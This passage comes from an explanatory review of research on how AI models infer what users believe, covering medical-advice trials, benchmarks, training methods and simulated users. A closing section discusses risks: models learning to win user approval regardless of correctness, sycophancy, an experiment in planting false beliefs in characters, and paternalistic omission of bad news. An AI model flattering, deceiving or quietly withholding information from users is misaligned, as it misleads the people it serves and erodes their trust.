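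On average, 26 percentage points of the loss came before the model had named a relevant condition, and at least 34 came afterwards. Scoring may explain some of the later loss. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, which favored longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

The first drop suggests that the models didn't get the information they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those, sometimes because the model asked, but not in the other nine. The paper doesn't report how often asking would have brought out a missing symptom, so we can't tell how much of this loss came from users leaving things out and how much from models failing to ask.

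Doctors take a history because they don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the one they finally accepted. Models can be poor at seeking information even when they aren't relying on a patient who might leave things out. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 models worked through 20 complex blood-cancer cases and could request test results. They obtained about 57% of the available results in each of the first two rounds and 26% in the last. Newer models performed better overall.

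The second drop came after the model had given a right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. An assistant that recognised that users were struggling to choose could have said which possibility was most urgent and why. But some participants may have skimmed or distrusted the replies, and the trial didn't test whether understanding the user better would have helped.

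Some of the failures had little to do with misreading users. When two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Participants also made the model's task harder by asking narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one seems to have withheld information to test the model.

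The trial therefore measures how much was lost in the whole interaction, and an unknown part of that loss came from misreading the user. Its participants weren't ill, and it ran from August to October 2024 with models their makers have since replaced. Those models already had enough medical knowledge to name a relevant condition over 90% of the time, though newer ones may have more.

### What partners leave out

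People working with other people also leave things out. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, studied 20 pairs who had to find and photograph targets in a video game. One player had written descriptions of the targets but couldn't see far, while the other had powerful binoculars but no descriptions. A language model tracked what each player seemed to believe and counted 1,447 mismatches over four eight-minute rounds, from 44 to 176 per team.

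Most of the mismatches were omissions, in which one player lacked a belief the other held. Contradictory beliefs were less common, and plainly false ones were rare. The design made this pattern more likely by giving each player information the other needed. Still, an assistant and its user are often in a similar position, since the user knows the situation and the assistant knows the subject.

The study offers little evidence that such mismatches hurt a team's results. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz compared the performance of only two teams. The one with fewer mismatches scored 8 points out of 19, and the other scored 5. A team's average number of mismatches in the first three rounds predicted its number in the fourth, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers point out that this may only mean that some pairs consistently have more mismatches than others.

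No AI took part in those games. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2026) tested whether a model could follow what human teammates believe. It used six recorded conversations between a person searching a building and a director with a flawed map. After each utterance, three models listed the beliefs, goals and commitments of both speakers. Two people did the same from the transcript alone, and two people who could also watch a video of the search produced the reference record.

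The models often recorded beliefs that the reference neither confirmed nor contradicted. Claude Sonnet 4 recorded 1,510 of these, OpenAI's o3-mini 645 and Google's Gemma 446, compared with 233 for the people working from the transcript. An assistant that invents beliefs for its teammates could leave out something they need to hear because it assumes they already know it.

The comparison is rough, however, because each model judged its own record against the reference, while Claude judged the people's. When the researchers checked one conversation by hand, only 52% of the mismatches Claude had found in the people's record were real. Nobody acted on these records, so the study measures errors in tracking beliefs, not how much those errors would harm a team's work.

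### Gains on exam questions

Joint work can also go well. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed existing data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered at least three questions alone and then nine with an AI model. The original experimenters had randomly assigned the model, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The data covered 396 questions and 11,008 answers.

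Working alone, people got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Riedl and Weidmann then estimated how much each model helped people, allowing for the difficulty of the questions and each person's ability. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points. Llama raised it by 16, even though it did worse alone than the average person. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap.

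The analysis gives each person two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI:

alone: P(correct) = σ(θ − β)
with AI: P(correct) = σ(κ − (β + γ))

Here β is the question's difficulty for someone working alone, and γ is the change in that difficulty when people have AI help. The function σ, used in probes, turns any number into a probability. If β and γ are both 0, someone with a θ of 0 and a κ of 1 has a 50% chance of answering correctly alone and a 73% chance with AI.

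The two abilities had a correlation of 0.34, so the people who did best alone were only somewhat more likely to do best with AI. That figure comes largely from people who answered only three questions without AI. Among those who answered six, the correlation was 0.64. The abilities still appear distinct, but they may overlap more than the main result suggests.

People gained here, but the medical participants did no better than the control group. One likely reason for the difference is that the exam questions came ready to paste into the chat, with their answer options. The medical participants had to pick out the relevant facts from a page that also described their character's life and medical history. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, replies tended to be worse when users had changed more of a question's wording, which fits this explanation. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the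 comparison is only suggestive.

### Users who think about what the AI knows

To find out why some people gained more than others, Riedl and Weidmann had GPT-4.1 rate each user's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind. The signs included telling the AI that they were beginners in physics, asking whether it could be wrong, and thanking it. Writing "answer this question" without including the question counted against the user.

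People with higher ratings did better with AI, but the ratings had no clear relationship with how well they did alone. The contrast is not very sharp, because the estimated effect when working alone was also positive, at 0.40 on the scale of the formula (95% interval −0.16 to 0.99). Working with AI added 0.65 to the effect, with an interval (0.02 to 1.26) that only just excludes zero. This added effect was larger, at 1.53, when the ratings covered only reasoning about what the AI knows and excluded signs such as politeness.

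Users with higher ratings also received better replies. The same person tended to get a better reply on questions where their messages were rated higher than usual, and a fixed trait such as experience with chatbots can't explain that pattern.

But a message can score highly and work well because it is informative. Someone who writes "I'm a beginner and I got 12, is my method right?" gives the AI more information, whether or not they thought about what it knew. The association grew stronger when Riedl and Weidmann adjusted for the messages' length, readability and spelling, among other things, but those are crude measures of how useful a message is. GPT-4.1 rated both the messages and the quality of the replies, so its preferences could have influenced both sets of ratings. The study didn't randomly assign users to think harder about the AI, and Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they can't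 establish cause.

### Does the AI adapt to the user?

Riedl and Weidmann also conclude that people adapt to the AI but current models don't yet adapt to people. They argue that if both sides were adapting, some pairs of people and AI models would do unusually well on certain questions, but they found no such pattern. Once they had allowed for the average gain at each level of difficulty, a person's gain from AI, measured on the formula's scale, was about the same on easy and hard questions. Their test would probably have detected a variation about a sixth as large as the differences in gains between people, but could have missed smaller ones.

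The missing pattern is weak evidence about the AI. If a model adapted equally well to everyone, all its users would gain and the results would look just as regular. The questions also gave the models little to adapt to, because every user wanted the right option and often had no reason to reveal anything else. The study covered only two models, both from 2024, and didn't vary how either one modelled its users. Riedl and Weidmann present the conclusion as one interpretation that fits the data.

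A more direct sign of trouble is that people sometimes did worse with AI even when its advice was right. Riedl and Weidmann estimated how often someone would answer correctly alone but wrongly with AI, and split the total in two:

harm = P(advice wrong) × P(harm, given wrong advice) + P(advice right) × P(harm, given right advice)

For Llama, the first part was 0.58 × 0.129, or about 7.5% of answers, and the second was 4.8%. For GPT-4o, the first part was 0.31 × 0.10, or about 3.1%, and the second was 5.6%. So with GPT-4o, the better model, most of the harm occurred despite correct advice. These users may have misunderstood or disbelieved the explanation, and an assistant that checked whether they had understood it might have helped.

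The percentages come from simulated answers, because nobody answered the same question both ways for this estimate. Someone who usually gets a question right will occasionally miss it, so some of the apparent harm may be due to chance. Harm was also much rarer than benefit. With GPT-4o, an estimated 29% of answers changed from wrong to right and 8.6% from right to wrong.

### Giving a model the user's belief

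We can only infer how much of the loss in these studies of real people comes from misreading them. Ruan and colleagues, whose formula for inferring a user's belief appeared earlier, directly varied the information a model had about the user. Their benchmark, SynchToM, has 390 cases, with 120 about personal preferences, 100 about education, 100 about software and 70 about culture.

Language models generated the users and their mistakes from existing test material. In each case, the user holds a false belief and makes a request that would be sensible if the belief were true. The user then takes ten steps based on the belief, each of which fails or seems to confirm it. The model being tested has to explain the belief, describe the user and solve the real problem, and another model marks its answers against a checklist. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, one of the strongest of the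 11 models tested, before it had seen any of the user's steps and after it had seen all ten.

| Cases | Belief, no steps | Belief, ten steps | Solution, no steps | Solution, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 42.2 | 61.3 | 38.8 | 81.0 |
| Culture | 70.8 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 73.0 |
| Software | 68.4 | 70.2 | 39.9 | 69.4 |
| Education | 58.7 | 64.6 | 56.7 | 68.1 |

On the software cases, GPT-5's solutions improved by 30 points while its account of the user's belief hardly changed. A model also learns about the fault from each failed step, so it can get better at solving the problem without understanding the user any better. The weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 39 for belief and 27 for solutions on the same cases after ten steps.

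Ruan and colleagues then gave three models the user's true belief, a true description of the user, or both. In another condition, they supplied the belief and description from a different case. The table shows how this affected Gemini 3 Pro's solution scores.

| Cases | Steps seen | Nothing added | True belief and description | Those of another case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | None | 39.6 | 45.5 | 25.9 |
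| Culture | None | 60.0 | 78.2 | 49.5 |
| Software | None | 36.7 | 43.0 | 30.4 |
| Education | None | 56.7 | 61.8 | 46.2 |
| Preferences | Ten | 73.6 | 75.9 | 71.8 |
| Culture | Ten | 73.1 | 78.3 | 71.7 |
| Software | Ten | 61.4 | 68.4 | 60.8 |
| Education | Ten | 66.5 | 67.8 | 67.1 |

The added information affected Gemini most when it had seen none of the user's actions. After ten steps, false information lowered its score by less than two points in any domain and slightly raised its score on education. Gemini could presumably detect that the description didn't fit the user's actions. False information affected the much smaller Qwen3-8B more, lowering its score on the culture cases from 41.9 to 32.6 even after ten steps. Even true information sometimes hurt, lowering MiniMax-M2.1's score on education from 71.0 to 68.1 when all ten steps were available.

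These results measure the effect of giving a model right or wrong information about a user, which is closer to the cost of misreading than anything in the studies of real people. But a description of the user's belief can also reveal facts about the problem. A model that has seen only a vague request learns a lot when told that the user has mistaken a jar of sesame paste for soup base. A fairer comparison would give a second group of models equally specific facts about the problem without mentioning the user. Giving a model someone else's belief in place of the user's also creates a cruder error than most real misreadings.

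Simulated users are also a weak substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real ones. Scenarios that were hard for the simulated patients weren't reliably hard for people. Simulated cooks and programmers might be just as misleading.

### The hot pot that wouldn't thicken

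One SynchToM case shows how understanding the user well can make a difference. A Western home cook is making Chinese hot pot, in which diners cook food in a shared pot of broth, and asks how to dissolve sesame paste in a large pot of boiling water to make the stock. The cook assumes the paste works like miso or a stock cube, but it is an oily ingredient for dipping sauce. It doesn't dissolve in water, and it wouldn't make a proper stock if it did.

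The cook turns up the heat and stirs harder, then adds soy sauce because the water looks pale. In the ninth step, the cook whisks a little paste with water in a small bowl and gets a smooth, creamy liquid. This is how to make the dipping sauce, but the cook takes it as proof that the method works, tries it in the big pot and ruins the dish.

InternLM, a small open model, inferred that the cook expected heat and stirring to eventually dissolve the paste. It recommended an egg yolk or starch to bind the oil and water, which might have left the cook with thickened sesame water. It also suggested ready-made stock as an alternative, but didn't explain that the paste was the wrong ingredient for stock.

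GPT-5 correctly inferred that the cook had mistaken the paste for a soup concentrate, and that success with a small bowl had strengthened the mistake. It advised making a proper broth first, then serving the paste as a dipping sauce or mixing a small amount into the broth. The advice corrected the belief and still gave the cook a way to make sesame-flavoured soup.

Ruan and colleagues attribute the difference to theory of mind, but GPT-5 may also have learned more about Chinese food. A model that has never learned what sesame paste is for can't recognize the cook's mistake, however well it infers people's beliefs. To separate the two explanations, one could ask InternLM directly whether hot pot stock is made from sesame paste. If it answered correctly, that would suggest it failed to apply what it had learned when advising the cook, like the failures on SimpleToM.

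### When mental states add nothing

Information about a partner's mental state doesn't always improve joint work. *Limits of Theory of Mind Modelling in Dialogue-Based Collaborative Plan Acquisition* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a task based on the video game Minecraft. Two players have to make a material together, but each has different tools and only part of the recipe. A computer model follows their conversation and predicts which recipe steps each player is missing.

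Earlier researchers had reported that the model predicted the missing steps better when it received features learned from questions about the players' minds. During the game, the players had answered pop-up questions about what their partner had made so far, knew how to make and was making now. The researchers trained a second model to predict these answers and passed its internal features to the first.

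Bortoletto and colleagues found that a better representation of the recipe mattered far more. They represented it as a network of materials and used the rules of the game to rule out impossible links. This raised the score for predicting the steps missing from a player's own part from 27.7 to 57.6, without any information about mental states. The score, out of 100, combines how many missing steps the model found with how many of its guesses were right. Adding the learned features gave scores between 57.1 and 58.5, with no statistically significant differences. The gains in the earlier system weren't significant either.

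They also replaced the learned features with the players' actual answers about each other. Their own model still improved by less than one point, though the older system got somewhat better at predicting the partner's missing steps. They then tested whether the features were specific to mental states. A simple classifier predicted what a player was making slightly better from a model trained only on missing steps than from one trained on the questions about players' minds. The theory-of-mind features may therefore have reflected general patterns in the game, although models might also learn something about mental states by filling in recipes.

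The models were small, older in design than today's assistants and trained on a single dataset, so the result may not carry over to something like GPT-5. It still suggests why SynchToM found a benefit and the Minecraft study didn't. Ruan and colleagues built every case around a false belief that caused the user's failure, so knowing the belief helped explain what had gone wrong. In the Minecraft task, knowing that a partner has already made a gold block may be no help in working out which step is missing from the recipe.

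How much harm it does to misread a user depends on whether a correct reading would have changed the reply. If the configuration file had been broken, the seven steps would have fixed the shop, even though the assistant never considered what the shop's owner believed.

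## Training and designing assistants to anticipate their users

A correct picture of the user helps only if the assistant uses it before replying. One way to encourage this is to have the assistant draft a reply and predict how the user will respond. The shop owner would have responded to the seven steps by saying that her shop was still down and her payment settings were gone. An assistant that predicted this could have rewritten its reply before sending it. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained a small model to work this way.

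### Drafting, predicting and revising

In each round, the model writes a short plan, then chooses to ask, commit or draft. If it asks, it shows the user a clarifying question. If it commits, the last draft the user saw becomes the final answer. If it drafts, it keeps the new draft hidden and predicts the user's reply to it. Fixed rules based on typical phrases classify the predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied. The model revises until it predicts a satisfied reply or has made three revisions, then shows the user the latest draft.

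The model learns to predict by comparing its predictions with the user's replies. No one replies to the hidden drafts during the conversation, so the researchers ask the user afterwards how they would have replied to each one. This is practical because another language model plays the user. For a single draft, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

prediction loss = −(1 / *n*) × log P(reply | conversation, drafts and predictions so far)

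Here *n* is the number of tokens in the user's reply. The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to what the user wrote. If a reply has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 1.04. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.5, the loss drops to 0.46.

The model also learns by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more common if it earns a high reward. Each conversation earns

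reward = task score − 0.01 × effort

effort = 0.5 × (user's turns / maximum) + 0.1 × (user's tokens / budget) + 0.4 × (assistant's visible tokens / budget)

The task score and the effort both run from 0 to 1, and effort can lower the reward by at most 0.01. Effort still matters because the method compares several attempts at the same task and rescales the differences between their rewards. When all the attempts get the same task score, effort alone determines which ones the model learns to imitate.

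The assistant was Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-32B played the users. The table gives the percentage of competition maths problems solved, the percentage of program tests passed, and a score out of 100 for how closely a document's wording matched a reference article.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, no drafting loop | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
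| Drafting loop, no prediction training | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Drafting loop and prediction training | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

Maths scores rose from 74.1% to 79.6%. The drafting loop accounts for 3.7 points of the rise and prediction training for the other 1.8, a gain about as large as the uncertainty in each score. The evidence for prediction training is more convincing across all three tasks, because it raised scores on each of them, with or without the effort penalty. It also cut the number of replies users had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, but had little effect on the number in maths.

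Prediction training improved the model's predictions. In coding, their word overlap with the user's replies reached 43.8 out of 100, compared with 12.8 without the training. But the simulated users had reference information about the task, whereas a real person who needs help with a maths problem usually doesn't know the answer. Maths conversations also ended as soon as the model showed the right answer, so predicting whether a simulated user would be satisfied was close to predicting whether the answer was right. The model may therefore have learned to check its own work, which is useful but doesn't require any idea of what the user believes.

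By the end of training, the model never asked questions in maths and rarely did in coding, but questions still made up about a third of its actions in writing tasks. When Zeng and colleagues added a bonus for varying its actions, it asked more often and scored lower on all three tasks. The bonus rewarded variety whether or not the questions were useful, so the result doesn't show that well-chosen questions do harm. After a wrong draft, the simulated users only had to read it and reply again, whereas the shop owner lost her payment settings, so asking her a question first would have been worth the delay.

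### How closely simulated users resemble people

Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step. Other research suggests that results will be weaker with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users.

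The researchers also scored each simulated user from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched the people in behaviour, ratings of the agent and how often the agent succeeded. The best, played by DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated users tended to be wordier and more polite than people, and to give more information at once. Of people's messages, 29% were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Instructions to behave more like a person made GPT-5-mini more realistic in some respects but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. The people were playing assigned roles, though, and may have behaved differently from customers with their own money at stake.

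Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared simulated users with people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 24 simulators the goals of real WildChat users, sorted everyone's behaviour into 500 types and measured how much the mix of types differed. Identical mixes score 0. Two groups of real users differed by 0.03 in coding and 0.02 in writing. The closest general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.25 in coding and 0.47 in writing. Prediction training reduced the number of replies most in writing, where simulated users are least like real ones, so the reduction may not carry over to real users.

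Someone reading simulated conversations one at a time can miss how simulated users differ from real ones. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an AI judge gave simulated users an average score of 0.85, against 0.77 for a set of reference dialogues. The paper warns against concluding that the simulated users are more human, since their conversations were longer and the scoring favoured follow-up messages. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) instead compares simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones from 16 areas of chatbot use, and finds that simulated users don't reproduce some behaviour specific to particular areas.

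### Rewarding what happens later

An assistant trained with simulated users can still help real ones. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used simulation to reward a reply for its later effects. Their method continues the conversation for a few simulated turns after each possible reply and calculates

value of a reply = average over continuations of (task success + interaction rating − length penalty)

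Another model rates the interaction, and the length penalty discourages long conversations.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into tokens. One reply immediately provides code, but it also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. Another reply first asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but the question rated better when simulated continuations of the conversation were taken into account.

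CollabLLM looks ahead in the conversation only during training, so it has to learn then which replies tend to lead to good results. The model in Collaborative Theory of Mind also writes a prediction of the user's reply when it is in use.

The researchers trained CollabLLM from Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o-mini playing the users, then tested it with 201 people writing documents such as blog posts and personal statements. People who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original Llama and spent 10.4% less time. They also spent 15.6% less time than people who used Llama with instructions to ask questions. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while another disliked having to repeat information to CollabLLM. Participants rated their own documents, so the study is stronger evidence that CollabLLM made writing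 faster and more satisfying than that it improved the documents.

CollabLLM also asked for clarification more often on a task outside its training, doing so for 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original Llama. However, it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. Some of its added questions were therefore unnecessary, which may explain some of the complaints about repetition.

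### Written user models

Training of this kind changes the model in the same way for everyone, so to adapt to a particular person over time, an assistant also needs a record of that person. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired a coding agent, which writes and tests software, with a second agent that builds a profile of the user. The second agent stores past sessions, summarises what the user wanted and seemed to feel in each one, and combines the summaries into the profile. When a request is unclear, the coding agent can consult the second agent about what the user probably means.

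The researchers tested the system on 500 software problems with vague instructions. GPT-5 played users based on 15 developer profiles drawn from 453 real sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent, the system solved 59.7% of the problems, compared with 18.1% without the second agent. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%.) Letting the coding agent search the raw records itself worked less well with every model tested, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. On a similar benchmark without past sessions, the second agent raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate less, from 51.9% to 63.4%.

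Seventeen professional developers also used ToM-SWE in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions as written and another 12% with changes. Some suggestions were as general as keeping code edits to a minimum, which many developers might accept from an agent with no information about them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the notes contributed or whether they made the developers more productive.

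A written user model can also be a temporary aid to reasoning. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) makes a model record what each person in a story could observe, what they would therefore believe and how they would act. Its rules prevent the model from updating a person's belief based on an event the person didn't see. Across five benchmarks, the method raised average accuracy from 73% to 96% for GPT-5.4 and from 46% to 95% for the much smaller Qwen3-14B.

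These tests involve characters rather than users, despite the method's name. The stories provide much of the evidence about what each character could see or hear, but a user's message may reveal little about what the user has seen. According to Zeng and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gong and colleagues found that better performance on fixed tests of theory of mind may not improve interaction. Ruan and colleagues, who created SynchToM, moved closer to practical use by training agents to detect and resolve mismatches between users' beliefs and the actual situation.

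### What OpenAI asks of its models

Even if an assistant can predict a user's reaction, its developer has to decide how it should use that prediction. OpenAI publishes its decisions in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a version under which models should understand the user's goals, clarify assumptions and give critical feedback, but not steer people towards an agenda.

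Under these rules, the assistant should both infer what a user leaves unsaid and disagree when necessary. It would guess that the shop owner wanted to keep her payment settings, even though she mentioned only the configuration file, and it would tell her that the file probably wasn't at fault. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) gives a similar example of taking a request too literally, in which an assistant asked to "clean up my desktop" deletes all the files.

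OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue. It also says that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society would put the company in the position of judging morality.

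A published rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI announced the rules on critical feedback in February 2025, about ten weeks before it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

### The case against richer user models

An assistant that predicts users' replies well could choose its words to produce a particular reply. In Collaborative Theory of Mind, the model stops revising when it predicts that the user will be satisfied, but its reward depends mainly on solving the task, so a misleading draft that fails the tests gets little reward. Many everyday requests have no such tests, and if a developer rewarded users' approval instead, the model could learn to say whatever each person would approve of, whether or not it is correct.

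In the simulated tests of ToM-SWE, simulated users were sometimes highly satisfied even when the agent failed the task. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 21.5% when the second agent was used and 8.8% when it wasn't. Zhou and colleagues read 44 of these cases and concluded that the simulated users had valued clear communication and visible progress, and had not been misled about the outcome. A real user who can't easily test the code might take the same clear communication as a sign that the problem is fixed.

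*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could make characters believe something without talking to them. For example, a model might have to make one character believe that an object was in the kitchen when it was elsewhere. The model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms to control what they saw. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants.

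All the models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with false beliefs were about a sixth of those with true beliefs. Slater and colleagues see this as a positive sign for alignment, but it is weak evidence that models are reluctant to deceive. The human participants showed the same pattern, and creating a false belief takes more planning because the model has to hide some events. The characters also only followed directions and observed, whereas a user can ask questions or check the facts.

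Privacy is a concern even if the assistant never manipulates anyone. ToM-SWE's notes include estimates of users' emotional states as well as their coding habits. An employer with access to these notes might learn which developers had seemed frustrated or uncertain, even though they had only asked for help with code.

Some of an assistant's inferences may also be stereotypes. In the dashboard study described earlier, changing a model's internal estimate of a user's wealth changed its travel advice. An assistant might likewise take spelling mistakes as a sign of little education and simplify its answer to a medical question. If it stores that guess, it may simplify later answers too, and the user may never find out that it left anything out.

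Accurate predictions can lead to paternalism, in which the assistant decides what is good for users without consulting them. An assistant might correctly predict that survival figures will upset a patient and cut the figures from its draft. The patient sees only the final version, so they can't object to the omission. Predicting the patient's distress more accurately wouldn't show whether they would still want to see the figures.

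### Letting users see and correct the picture

One safeguard is to let people correct what the assistant has inferred about them. Kim, Islam and Goel describe SAMI, a system that needs this safeguard, in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). SAMI uses details from students' posts to introduce them to one another on an online computer science course at Georgia Tech. It has served more than 11,000 users, who frequently asked for changes to its records because it had misunderstood them or their circumstances had changed.

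In the researchers' example, a student writes that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as their current location. Under the proposed design, the student points out the mistake, and SAMI traces it to the step that extracted details from the post, corrects the record, and explains what it changed. Students can notice this kind of error because it leads to odd recommendations. A wrong guess about their education or confidence would be harder to notice, so an assistant would have to show students such guesses before they could correct them.

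Editing the notes also doesn't change what the model infers from the current conversation. If a user deletes a note describing them as a beginner, the model may draw the same conclusion from their next message. A dashboard like the one described earlier could reveal such assumptions, but that dashboard was sometimes wrong.

An assistant can also ask instead of guessing. A patient can say in one turn whether they want to see survival figures, so the assistant doesn't have to judge how much bad news they can take. Repeated questions irritate people, so it makes sense to save them for when the assistant is unsure or a wrong guess could do serious harm. In the ToM-SWE study, the second agent was typically 90% to 95% confident in its successful suggestions, but often only about 70% confident in those that failed. If that pattern holds, an assistant could use its confidence to help decide when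 to ask.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers of systems like ToM-SWE obtain explicit consent, tell users what the system stores and why, store as little as possible, restrict access and let users delete their data. They also suggest keeping the notes about a user on that user's device while the coding agent runs elsewhere. This would reduce what leaves the device, but not everything would stay private, because the coding agent would still receive any advice based on the notes.

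These measures don't prevent an assistant from using an authorised profile to flatter or mislead the user. Developers could test for this by asking the same medical question with different user profiles. The wording and level of detail might reasonably vary with what each user knows, but the recommended dose and safety warnings should be the same for users with the same relevant medical history.
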